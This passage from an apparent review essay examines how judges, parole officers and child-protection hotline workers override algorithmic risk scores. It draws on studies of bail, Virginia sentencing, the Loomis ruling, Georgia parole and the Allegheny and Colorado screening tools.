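Weaker judges were more likely than stronger ones to jail people whose reports showed that they had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more likely to release people with aggravating factors or a charge of violence against an adult, both of which did predict misconduct. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the stronger ones said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to race.

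The weaker judges also reacted more to dramatic events in other cases. After hearing the case of a defendant who had been on pretrial release and now faced a charge of homicide or another serious violent crime, they released 5.6 percentage points fewer unrelated defendants over the next four shifts, while the stronger judges hardly changed. Across all judges, release rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants. Rates were back to normal by the fourth shift, which suggests that the judges had learned nothing lasting about risk.

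All this explains only a small part of the stronger judges' advantage. They lowered misconduct by 1.5 percentage points compared with the score, and the facts that the researchers coded from the reports predicted almost none of that reduction. The judges' valuable private information is therefore mostly inferred from the part of their results that nothing on record explains. They may have noticed details in the description of the charges, or combinations of facts, that the researchers' categories missed.

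The stronger judges may also have been better at choosing conditions of release. They ordered drug or alcohol conditions about 9 percentage points more often than the weaker judges and pretrial supervision about 13 points more often, while the weaker judges relied more on money bail. If treatment and supervision reduce misconduct, some of the stronger judges' success came from changing what defendants did after release rather than from predicting who was dangerous.

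### The defendants whom judges misjudge

An earlier study helps to explain why so many overrides go wrong. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a model on bail records and compared its predictions with judges' decisions. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, reports that the study found judges had the most trouble with high-risk defendants. Judges released people with a 75% predicted risk of misconduct at nearly the same rate as people with a 48% risk. The extra people jailed by stricter judges came from all levels of risk, instead of the riskiest first.

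Judges made errors related to the current charge because they tended to release high-risk people whose latest arrest was for something minor and to treat low-risk people as dangerous if the latest charge was serious. In simulations, the model could reduce misconduct by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%. Kleinberg and colleagues also built a model that only imitated the judges, and it still did better than they did. It used no information that the judges lacked, so its advantage must have come from applying their habits more consistently.

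These gains depend on assumptions about what judges want. Rambachan (2024) analysed the same data with weaker assumptions and, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing judges' decisions only where they made such mistakes improved outcomes. Replacing all of their decisions might or might not help, depending on how one weighed jailing against misconduct.

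### A randomised trial with a different result

Researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial of a widely used risk score called the Public Safety Assessment. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 cases from the trial. The statistician Kosuke Imai, who co-wrote the paper, had led an earlier analysis in 2023. The assessment uses the defendant's age and nine factors from their criminal history to rate the risks of missing court, of a new crime and of a new violent crime. A fixed formula uses these ratings to recommend either cash bail or a "signature bond", which is release without a deposit. The judge received this recommendation in about half of the cases, chosen at random, and decided the rest without it.

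Random assignment solves part of the measurement problem. Suppose the judge sees 1,000 defendants with the score and 1,000 without it, and about 750 in each group would commit no new crime if released. Nobody knows this number, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. If the judge releases 620 of these people with the score and 600 without it, the score has spared about 20 people an unnecessary cash bail, whatever the true total is.

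In the trial, the judge agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, but still went against it in roughly 30% of cases. Seeing the score did not significantly change the rate of wrong decisions, the number of unnecessary cash bails or the number of releases that ended in a new arrest.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated how the score would have done if it had decided cases alone, which it never did. They could do this because the score was usually harsher than the judge when the two disagreed. If the judge released someone for whom the score had recommended cash bail, the outcome showed whether bail would have been unnecessary. The result of following the score was unknown only when the judge was harsher, so the researchers could set upper and lower limits on the score's errors.

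Within those limits, using the score alone would have led to clearly more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions did. The score was not clearly better or worse at identifying people who would commit a new crime. Its total error rate among non-white defendants was also clearly higher than the judge's. Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judge when given the same inputs as the score. A newer model might do better, but it would still have only those few inputs about each defendant.

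These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method. The results could change with the full data.

### Why the two studies can both be right

The most important difference between the two studies is whether they tested the score's cut-off. Angelova and colleagues used the score to choose whom to release but fixed how many people were released, so an overly strict cut-off could not hurt its results. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendation as it stood, including its cut-off between release and cash bail. A score can rank defendants better than a judge does and still produce more mistakes if its cut-off is too low.

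The table shows how this could happen with 1,000 hypothetical defendants, of whom 250 would commit a new crime if released.

| Who decides | People given bail | Unnecessary bail | Released, then rearrested | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 200 | 130 | 180 | 310 |
| Score with its own cut-off | 400 | 250 | 100 | 350 |
| Score, giving bail to as many people as the judge | 200 | 110 | 160 | 270 |

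With its own cut-off, this score makes 40 more errors than the judge, but it makes 40 fewer if the cut-off is set so that the same number of people get bail as under the judge.

The ranking also depends on how one weighs the errors. If a release that ends in a new arrest counts twice as much as an unnecessary bail, the judge's errors total 490 and the score's errors, with its own cut-off, total 450, so the score is now ahead. In the real trial, the judge was clearly better than the score when an unnecessary cash bail counted at least 1.78 times as much as a release that ended in a new crime. Below that ratio, the data did not show which was better. The score alone was not clearly better at any ratio between 1:100 and 100:1.

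The tools differed as well. The mid-Atlantic city tested its score on its own defendants and updated it several times, whereas many counties use the Public Safety Assessment, which is based on national data. The locally fitted score may have suited its population better. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools whose AUC ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. AUC is the chance that a tool scores a randomly chosen person who will misbehave higher than a randomly chosen person who won't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Tools in this range put the pair in the wrong order roughly a third of the time, which leaves a good judge plenty of room to improve on them.

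The choice of judge also matters, because Ben-Michael and colleagues describe their trial as a comparison of the same judge with and without the score. If skill varies as much as it did among the 62 judges in the mid-Atlantic city, a trial that happened to involve one of the better judges would make the score look bad. The choice of outcome is a less likely explanation. The trial's main results cover only new crimes, but the mid-Atlantic judges also did worse than their score when Angelova and colleagues counted only new arrests.

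Of the two studies, only the trial can show whether the score helped the judges who saw it, and it found no clear benefit. The mid-Atlantic study doesn't contradict this, because every judge in it had the score, so it can't show what they would have done without it.

### Recommendations and blame

A risk score differs from a recommendation because somebody still has to decide whether a given risk, such as 20%, is low enough for release. Kentucky judges already had defendants' risk levels when, in June 2011, the state began advising them not to set money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to study the effect of the recommendations separately from that of the risk levels.

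Albright compared low- and moderate-risk cases, where the advice was new, with high-risk cases, where nothing had changed. Decisions without money bail rose by about 50% in the first group. Some of that rise could have come from another part of the policy, which required judges to consider the risk levels. She estimated that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases, and she adjusted for the rest. After this adjustment, the recommendation alone accounted for a rise of 30–40% in marginal cases, those just below the line between moderate and high risk.

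She also looked at people with misdemeanour charges and no risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low-risk, so the score added no information. Even so, decisions without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright argues that the recommendation reduced the blame judges would face for mistakes. A judge who releases someone on their own initiative takes all the blame if that person commits a crime, but shares it with the recommendation's designers if the state had recommended release. Her results fit this account, though she infers it from the pattern of decisions. Automation bias or a wish to comply with a new state policy could also have made judges follow the advice.

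The selective labels problem makes the incentive stronger. Everyone can see when a release goes wrong, but no one can prove that a jailed defendant would have behaved. A judge who sees a good reason to release someone whose score calls for detention therefore takes a personal risk by doing so, while a judge who jails someone needlessly will probably never hear about the mistake. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city still released more than half of the people whose scores called for detention, so fear of blame is clearly not their only motive.

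Kentucky's response was unusually large. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had modest effects at most on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They cite a 2019 analysis that pooled 22 studies and found small reductions in jailing and reoffending, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. They see no sign that judges rely too heavily on the scores. Most tools in use are simple statistical formulas, and they found only one advanced machine-learning model in real use for predicting crime, by a parole board in Pennsylvania. There is little field evidence yet on how judges would respond to a more capable system.

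### How few overrides can be broken-leg cases

The 90% figure covers every kind of override, so it does not prove that judges cannot recognise exceptions. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode the score about 6,800 times. If 1% of all cases contained a true broken leg, a rare and decisive fact that the score left out, there would be about 380 such cases. Even if the judges had spotted every one, these would make up less than 6% of the overrides, and the rest would be ordinary disagreements about risk. A judge who was excellent at recognising broken legs could therefore still do worse than the score overall because of overrides prompted by an out-of-state address.

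The comparison between judges and their imitations comes closest to testing the ability to spot exceptions, since it isolates the judges' departures from their own habits. The stronger judges' departures helped, and a model built on common facts would struggle to predict them, as one would expect if some of them involved rare facts. But the comparison can't show whether a judge responded to a decisive fact that appears once in 1,000 cases or to an ordinary one, such as a drug problem, that the score omits but its next version could include.

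The Wisconsin trial has a similar limit. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for cases in which a judge should follow the score, and found them only among defendants with high risk ratings and a warning for violence. The best rule reduced the error rate by at most about one percentage point. But they searched by risk rating, and a broken leg is by definition something the ratings do not reflect.

To study such cases directly, researchers would need courts to record the reason for each override when the judge makes it, and enough overrides with the same reason to compare outcomes. The pretrial officers' notes in the mid-Atlantic city are a start. But if a judge followed the officer's advice and jailed the homeless defendant charged with child endangerment, no later event could show whether the officer was right about that person. An individual override can be checked only if it favours the defendant,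 because only then can the court see what the defendant does after release.

Bail research provides even less evidence about reflexivity. Angelova and colleagues chose to study bail partly because the law gives judges a single measurable aim, so the judges were not supposed to reconsider the criterion. Other research suggests that judges may not weigh many facts either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2001 experiment by Dhami and Ayton in which a two-factor rule best described how about three quarters of the participants decided bail. A later study of two British courts found the same pattern.

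The mid-Atlantic judges did each set their own policy on one matter, the share of defendants to release, as Lipsky described. The strictest released just over 70% of defendants and the most lenient over 95%, though they saw similar people under the same law. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the score at that judge's own release rate, so the comparison can't show which judge was right.

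## Sentencing: Virginia's risk scores and the Loomis ruling

Sentencing judges have more aims than the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city, whose single legal aim was to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low. A sentence should reflect what the offender deserves, deter others from crime, help the offender to reform and protect the public, and the judge may also want to show mercy. A risk score is mainly relevant to protecting the public, so it can be accurate and still miss what makes a case exceptional. For example, two people with the same 30% chance of reoffending may deserve very different punishments.

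This makes overrides harder to assess than they are in bail cases. If a judge gives a light sentence to someone who then reoffends, the judge may have misjudged the risk, or may have understood it and decided that a longer sentence would be unjust. Reoffending figures can show how much crime resulted from leniency, but not whether the leniency was justified.

### How Virginia's tool works

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and increased sentences for violent offenders. To free prison beds for them, the state aimed to divert 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, and its sentencing commission built a risk score to choose which ones. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studied what happened after the score came into use statewide in July 2002.

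The commission fitted the score to the records of 1,500 nonviolent offenders to predict who would be convicted of another felony within three years of returning to the community. It applies to people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences who have no violent convictions and whom the state's sentencing guidelines would send to jail or prison. A probation officer or prosecutor adds up points for the person's age, gender, employment, marital status, offence and criminal record. Being under 30 adds 13 points, more than the 9 added for having served five or more previous terms in jail or prison as an adult.

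The commission set the cutoff to pick out the 25% of offenders with the lowest risk. If someone scores below it, the official ticks the "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" box on the cover sheet. This usually means probation or another sentence without incarceration, though someone facing more than a year in prison might get a shorter jail term instead. The judge can ignore the recommendation. The judge can also find the score in the worksheets, but the score only ranks defendants and doesn't give a probability of reoffending.

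### Sentences changed but reoffending did not fall

People just above and just below the cutoff have almost the same score, but the tool recommends diversion only for those below it. Stevenson and Doleac found that defendants just above the cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% longer. The recommendation influenced judges, but they followed it in only 44% of the cases where the tool made it.

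To estimate the tool's effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after its introduction. An equal fall in both groups' sentences would probably have had another cause. They found no net change in how often eligible defendants went to jail or prison, or for how long. Sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk but rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest. The state had designed the tool only to reduce punishment, but judges apparently treated an unticked box as a reason to be stricter.

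Moving jail time from low-risk to high-risk people should reduce crime if the score tells the two groups apart better than judges do. However, in the working paper's main estimate, new felony convictions within three years rose by about one percentage point. Estimates using other periods and measures mostly showed no clear change. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) concluded that the tool had not detectably improved public safety or reduced incarceration.

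One possible reason is that the tool predicted reoffending poorly. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) gives its AUC as 0.579, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Their own machine-learning model, which used more information, reached 0.591. They suggest that the tool's AUC was low partly because it covered only people with similar, fairly minor offences, which leaves out the easiest comparisons.

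Virginia introduced a separate score for sex offenders in 2001. A high score raised the upper limit of the recommended sentence, and no score lowered it. Even so, Stevenson and Doleac found that sentences for rape became about 24% shorter on average. They think a low score may have protected judges from blame if someone they had treated leniently reoffended. Albright explains the Kentucky bail results in a similar way.

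### Leniency for young defendants

Young people are more likely to reoffend, so being young usually raises a defendant's risk score. Courts have traditionally counted youth in the defendant's favour, because young people are more impulsive, more easily influenced by their friends and likely to grow out of crime.

Suppose a 21-year-old and a 45-year-old commit the same theft, have the same record, and each have 28 points before the tool counts age. If the cutoff for diversion is 35 and only the younger one gets 13 points for age, the 45-year-old qualifies and the 21-year-old, with 41 points, does not. A judge could accept that the 21-year-old is more likely to reoffend and still think that person is less to blame.

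Judges in Virginia favoured young defendants. Stevenson and Doleac found that defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to be diverted than older defendants with the same score and the same sentence under the guidelines. This was true both for people the tool recommended for diversion and for those it did not. Judges diverted only 16% of the latter group overall.

The tool still raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points and lengthened their sentences by about 12%, relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges always followed the tool, the chance of incarceration rose by 15 points and sentences grew by roughly half (the working paper gives both 45% and 53%). Judges' discretion therefore spared young defendants most of that increase.

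Stevenson and Doleac estimated that judges' departures from the tool's advice also led to more incarceration overall than strict adherence would have. In one simulation in their appendix, everyone the tool classed as low-risk avoided jail, and the share of eligible defendants incarcerated fell by about 19 percentage points. When low-risk defendants facing prison got a year in jail instead, the share fell by about 7 points. Many of those who would have benefited were older defendants whom judges had jailed against the tool's advice.

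A judge can weigh youth as both a risk factor and a reason for leniency only if the judge knows how much it contributed to the score. Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin warn in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth* that judges may never weigh both when a tool gives age a heavy weight that they can't fully see. A judge who sees only "high risk" may take it as a sign of bad character when most of the points came from the defendant's age.

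### Whether the departures were judgement, error or bias

The judges may have underestimated how often young people reoffend, though Stevenson and Doleac doubt it because leniency for the young is an old and deliberate practice. Every American state, for example, has a separate justice system for people below a certain age. Sentencing records can't show which explanation is right, because a judge who underestimates the risk and one who knowingly accepts it may pass the same sentence.

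Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier research, including research on bail, may also have mistaken judges' mercy for bad prediction. This may explain some of the errors, but it doesn't fully explain the results from the mid-Atlantic city, where most judges did worse than the score even when Angelova and colleagues compared defendants within the same age group.

Stevenson and Doleac also found no sign that Virginia's judges had noticed risks that the tool missed. They used their own machine-learning model to look for such risks, and its predictions did not help explain when judges departed from the tool's recommendation. But the model used only recorded facts, such as age and previous convictions, so it could not have detected a true broken-leg case.

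The appendix also compares the sentences of different groups after adjusting for the risk score, the sentence under the guidelines, the judge and the machine-learning model's prediction. The percentages below are converted from the appendix's logarithmic estimates.

| Defendants | Difference in sentence length |
|---|---|
| Under 23, compared with older defendants | 23% shorter |
| Women, compared with men | 12% shorter |
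| Unemployed, compared with employed | 7% shorter |
| Black, compared with other defendants | 13% longer |

The first three differences could reflect mercy, for example if judges were reluctant to separate women from their children or sympathised with people who sold drugs because they were poor. The longer sentences for Black defendants are much harder to defend. Facts missing from the records might explain part of the gap, but bias is an obvious possibility. The tool had no detectable effect on racial disparities across the state, but in the courts that responded to it most, sentences for Black defendants rose by about 17% relative to those for white defendants, partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores.

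None of this shows that the judges were reflexive, in the sense of reconsidering a criterion in light of the case before them. A judge who is lenient to everyone under 23 is applying a different criterion, which a formula could apply equally well. The commission could have cut the points for youth, which would have made the score a worse prediction but perhaps a better guide to sentencing. But judges diverted only slightly more young people than older ones with similar scores, so they were not all following a blanket rule. The averages are consistent with some judges singling out the young defendants who deserved leniency, or with a few judges favouring all of them.

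Lawyers effectively made some of these decisions. Almost nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia came from guilty pleas, and the prosecution and defence often agreed on the sentence in advance. The judge had to approve the agreed sentence, but a prosecutor may have been the first to decide that a young defendant should avoid jail.

Judges also differed in how seriously they took the tool. In a survey of Virginia judges that Stevenson and Doleac cite, only half said they always or almost always considered the score. One judge remarked, "I also don't go to psychics".

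### Eric Loomis and the secret formula

The best-known legal challenge to risk scores in sentencing came from Wisconsin. Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates risk from 1 to 10 using a person's criminal file and an interview. It rated Loomis a high risk for pretrial misconduct, reoffending in general and violent reoffending.

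The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores. He sentenced Loomis to six years' confinement and five years' supervision. Loomis appealed, and in 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. Justice Bradley (2016) wrote the court's opinion in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*.

Loomis objected that he could not check whether the score was accurate, because Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treated its formula as a trade secret. The court replied that he had seen the same report as the judge. It said he could check the report's 21 questions and answers about his record, such as the number of times he had been arrested, and argue that other facts showed the score was wrong. This protects a defendant against mistakes in the answers, but not against a formula that gives a correct answer too much weight. For example,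 a young defendant who doesn't know how many points came from age can't easily ask the judge to discount them.

Loomis also argued that he had a right to an individual sentence, whereas the score described a group. Bradley accepted that COMPAS could identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual. Wisconsin's corrections department had explained that someone who was young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and had a history of failing on supervision would get a medium or high score for violence even if they had never committed a violent offence. The court nevertheless held that judges could consider a score when sentencing an individual if they weighed it alongside other facts. It expected judges to use their discretion, just as the department expected its staff to disagree with the score in about 10% of cases.

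Loomis's third objection was that COMPAS took gender into account. The court said this made the scores more accurate and that he had not shown the judge relied on gender.

### What the court allowed

Bradley recognised that sentences have purposes COMPAS was not built to serve, including retribution and deterrence, and called the tool "a poor fit" for deciding how long or severe a sentence should be. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to incarcerate someone or how severe the sentence should be. They may consider it in deciding whether the person can live safely in the community under supervision, as long as it isn't the deciding factor. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

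These limits are difficult to apply together. A judge may use the score to help assess whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, but not to decide whether to incarcerate them. When a judge decides that someone can't be supervised safely, the usual result is incarceration, so a single decision answers both questions.

The court also required a written warning in every sentencing report that contains COMPAS scores. The warning must tell judges that:

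- Northpointe has kept the formula secret;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have asked whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high-risk;
- nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need regular updating;
- COMPAS was meant for corrections staff and not for sentencing.

The warning about minority offenders partly reflected a dispute that had begun seven weeks earlier. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, analysed the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in a Florida county. It found that COMPAS had wrongly labelled Black defendants as likely reoffenders at almost twice the rate for white defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis, and the court said it was in no position to judge the research.

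### Whether warnings change decisions

Loomis's own case gives some reason to doubt that warnings work. As Bradley noted, the report his judge received already contained a warning against using risk scores to decide how harsh a sentence should be or whether to incarcerate someone. The judge still cited the score when he ruled out probation.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court concluded that the sentencing judge had given the COMPAS score little or no weight, because he later said he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without it. He may have been right, since Loomis had a long record and his lawyer conceded that there would have been no challenge to the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. But people can't easily know what they would have decided without information they had already seen. Judges in Virginia could usually have pointed to other reasons for their sentences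 too, yet the tick in the risk-assessment box changed those sentences on average.

No study appears to have measured whether the Loomis warnings affect sentences. Researchers could compare the sentences of Wisconsin defendants who scored just above and just below the COMPAS cutoff for high risk, before and after the 2016 ruling. If the gap shrank after the ruling in Wisconsin but not in other states that used COMPAS, the warnings probably made judges rely less on the high-risk label.

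Even a judge who takes the warning seriously may not know how to use it, because it includes reasons to distrust the score but no estimate of how large the error might be. The judge can't tell whether to treat an 8 as a 7 or as a 4. Justice Abrahamson went further in her concurring opinion in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* and asked judges who consider a risk score to set out a meaningful process of reasoning on the record. An appeals court could at least examine that reasoning, though a judge might write it to justify a decision already made.

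### Parole officers who change the level of supervision

Corrections departments also use risk scores to decide how closely to supervise people after release, which is closer to what COMPAS was designed for. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) studies people released on parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015. An algorithm gave each person a risk score from 1 to 10, based on factors such as age and criminal history. It recommended standard supervision for scores up to 5, high for 6 to 8, and specialised for 9 and 10. Parole officers could override the recommendation in either direction.

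The study covers 8,352 people whose scores were next to a boundary between two levels. Officers followed the algorithm's recommendation in 74% of these cases, chose stricter supervision in 15% and chose lighter supervision in 11%. Within three years, police had arrested 62% of the people whose officers followed the recommendation, 55% of those who got stricter supervision and 63% of those who got lighter supervision. After adjusting for differences such as criminal history, Assamidanov and Powell estimated that choosing stricter supervision reduced rearrests by 5 to 8 percentage points. Choosing lighter supervision had no clear effect, though the estimates don't rule out an increase of 1 to 4 points, depending on the adjustments.

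They conclude that officers' discretion helps, but their evidence is weaker than they suggest. They say parolees were assigned to officers at random, which could have allowed a strong test comparing strict officers with lenient ones. Their main analysis instead compares people whose officers overrode the algorithm with those whose officers did not, and officers don't choose whom to override at random.

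Assamidanov and Powell argue that officers were stricter with riskier people, so the true benefit is probably larger. But the people supervised more strictly were slightly older on average and had fewer previous arrests for drug and property crimes, so they may have been less likely to be rearrested anyway. Powell also works for the Georgia department that supervises parolees.

The people who got stricter supervision had more convictions for violence. Officers may have been trying to prevent the most serious crimes, while the study counted any new arrest, however minor. If so, the officers and the researchers used different criteria, much as Virginia's judges and their risk tool did.

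Under recent guidance, agencies should settle such questions before they adopt a tool. In March 2026 a task force of the Council on Criminal Justice, an American policy organisation, published a framework for deciding whether and how to use AI. The Council's *Critical Case Studies* (2026), published in September, applies the framework to software that drafts police reports, general-purpose AI for public defenders, and tools that classify prisoners. According to the case studies, the same technology can raise different questions depending on its purpose, the people it affects and the capacity for oversight. This is sensible given the history of COMPAS, which moved from corrections departments into sentencing. But the three uses are hypothetical and none involves sentencing, so they offer judges no evidence about when to depart from a score.

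## Child protection: hotline workers and a mistaken risk score

Child protection hotlines in the United States take reports of suspected abuse or neglect from people such as teachers, doctors and police officers. The agency can't visit every family, so a worker or a team either "screens in" a report, which means sending an investigator, or "screens out" the report. Wrongly screening out a report can leave a child in danger, while a needless investigation can be intrusive and traumatic.

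Some agencies give the people making this decision a risk score. The evidence that people can make up for an algorithm's mistakes is stronger here than in bail, where most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm. Part of the evidence comes from a technical fault that showed hotline workers the wrong scores.

### What the Allegheny score predicts

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that the tool combined two models fitted to the county's hotline reports from April 2010 to July 2014. One model estimated the chance that the county would remove a child from home, and the other estimated the chance that somebody would report the child again. Both used county records about everyone connected with the report, including age and other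 demographics, past contact with child protection, use of public welfare, criminal history and behavioural health.

The tool converted each estimate into a score from 1 to 20. The worker saw only the highest score across both models and all the children in the report. If one child scored 15 for a new report and 17 for removal, and a sibling scored 9 for both, the worker saw 17. A removal score of 18 or more also produced a "mandatory screen-in" flag, but a worker could still screen out the family with a supervisor's approval.

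The score did not use what the caller had just said. The county meant it to help when the call was vague or inconclusive, because workers struggled to systematically use hundreds of pieces of information in the records.

Removal from home is also an imperfect measure of danger. The county decides on removals, usually after an investigation, so the decision to investigate affects whether the predicted removal happens.

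### When the score was wrong

After the launch, the county discovered that its live database queries sometimes returned zero for families with a history. For example, if a child's father had a criminal record and the family had been the subject of three earlier reports, a query that returned zero for both might lower the score from 18 to 12 and remove the flag. The county fixed the fault and disclosed it, which gave De-Arteaga and colleagues a rare chance to study how workers treat a mistaken score.

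The researchers recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the one the worker saw. They excluded reports without a score, reports that the law required the county to investigate, and families already under investigation. This left 11,802 reports on which workers had a choice.

Workers treated children with the same displayed score differently, so they were not simply following the number on the screen. Among children with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the screened-in children in the first group and 15% of those in the second.

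Workers also screened in 66% of all flagged children, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake. They still took the tool into account. Among children whose correct score called for a flag, the share screened in rose from 58% before the launch to 71% afterwards, although the overall share stayed at about 45%.

The main weakness is that the fault did not affect families at random. It could erase a history only from families that had one, and those families may have had more serious problems that callers described. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) examined this in a longer paper with the same main title. They adjusted for the correct score, the type of allegation, the month and the worker, and still found that the odds of workers screening in a family were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was correct.

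If workers had only been making up for the missing points, that ratio should have been close to 1. So the families with underestimated scores were probably at greater risk than even their correct scores implied. Investigators' decisions support this, since the odds that they would offer services or reopen an old case were about 2.8 times as high for these families. The study gives good evidence that workers did not follow the score blindly, but it can't show exactly how much of the error they corrected.

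There were also signs of automation bias. The flag appeared by mistake in 41 reports. Workers seemed more likely to screen these in than similar reports without a flag, and investigators seemed less likely to find that the family needed services. With so few cases, neither result met the researchers' standard for statistical significance. Workers may have resisted mistaken flags more than correct ones but still given them too much weight.

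### How workers could correct a fault they had not found

Workers still had the caller's account and could open the original records, which showed the correct history. They also had experience making these decisions without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these factors and workers' freedom to disagree all helped, but they could not test each one separately.

The tool did not explain its scores. If it had listed its inputs, workers might have noticed the false zeros and reported the fault. But they might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the records. Workers seem to have corrected many individual decisions without realising that the tool had a fault.

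Workers did not need reflexivity to overrule a faulty score, because a worker who opened a file and found three earlier reports had better information than the model. In effect, the fault turned ordinary facts into "broken legs", relevant facts that the worker knew and the model did not take into account. The families themselves need not have been unusual.

### The gap between Black and white children

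*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared workers' decisions in Allegheny County with what the tool would have done alone. The county then told the researchers that their data contained errors and gave them a corrected set. An *Extended Analysis* of the paper (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports the new results.

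On the corrected data, the tool alone would have screened in 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Workers using the tool screened in 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points. The original paper had found the tool more accurate than the workers at predicting the outcomes it was designed to predict, with accuracy of 51.0% against 46.5%. After the correction, accuracy was 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the workers, and Stapleton and colleagues concluded that neither was clearly more accurate.

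The tool alone would have led to more investigations overall, which explains part of the difference in the racial gap. Fogliato and colleagues made a fairer comparison by holding the number of investigations constant. The tool alone would then have screened in 66% of reports involving Black children and 51% of other reports, a gap of 15 points. With workers deciding, the gap was nine points, the same as before the county had the tool. Workers therefore prevented the tool from widening the gap but did not narrow it.

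A smaller gap doesn't prove that the decisions were better, since nobody knows how many children in each group needed an investigation. But one worker's reasoning shows how the difference might arise. In its summary of the study, the research group GroupLens (2022) describes a worker who checked criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs, and who thought a prison term from ten years earlier had no bearing on the present. This comes closer to reflexivity, because the worker asked what a criminal record was supposed to indicate about this family. A formula could also discount old convictions, but it would do so for every family.

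### A randomised trial in Colorado

The Allegheny studies can't show whether children were safer. Grimon and Mills (2025) tested this in *Better Together?*, using data from a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. They randomly assigned 4,681 children, by household, so that workers could see a risk score for some children but not for others. Teams of about five people discussed each report until they agreed on a decision.

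The score came from a simple statistical model and estimated how likely the agency was to remove the child from home within two years. The model had an AUC of 0.76, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It relied mainly on the family's history with child protection and did not use the current allegation.

In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Grimon and Mills report 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries when teams had the score, or about 34 fewer visits per 1,000 children from a baseline of 166. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 71 fewer visits to 3 more, so the reduction is likely but not certain. An earlier version put the reduction at 29%.

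The trial's main measure combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment. With the score, it was 0.05 standard deviations lower, a small average change that was only just statistically significant. The most severe cases fell more sharply. About 1.5% of children without the score were in the worst-affected 1% of the whole sample, compared with roughly 0.6% of those with it. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. The tool's developer co-led the research programme that included the trial, but the hospital records came from outside the agency, so they are a more independent measure than caseworkers' own decisions.

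### What the teams did with the score

When teams had the score, they chose different children to investigate among those with the same score. The total number of investigations did not change, and neither did the share of high-scoring children whom teams screened in. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children whom teams screened in with the score, compared with 6% without it. The children whom teams screened out with the score also seemed to come to less harm afterwards.

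Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on the new allegation. The teams' notes give this some support. When the score was available, notes were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about four points more likely to contain words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Almost all of the reduction in harm came from the roughly half of reports where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

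These signs of attention are indirect, and the average length of discussions did not change noticeably. Seeing the score may simply have reminded people that history mattered. Something similar may have happened in Allegheny County, where workers screened in more of the highest-risk families after the launch, even when the fault hid the flag. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the tool made workers pay more attention to the records in general.

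Teams may also have considered how much an investigation would help, as distinct from how much danger the child was in. Suppose one child has a 40% risk of serious harm, but an investigator visited last month and another visit would only lower the risk to 38%. A second child has a 15% risk that a visit would lower to 5%. The first child gets the higher score, but visiting the second would prevent five times as much harm. Within the previous year, the agency in the Colorado county had already investigated 30% of the children with the highest score.

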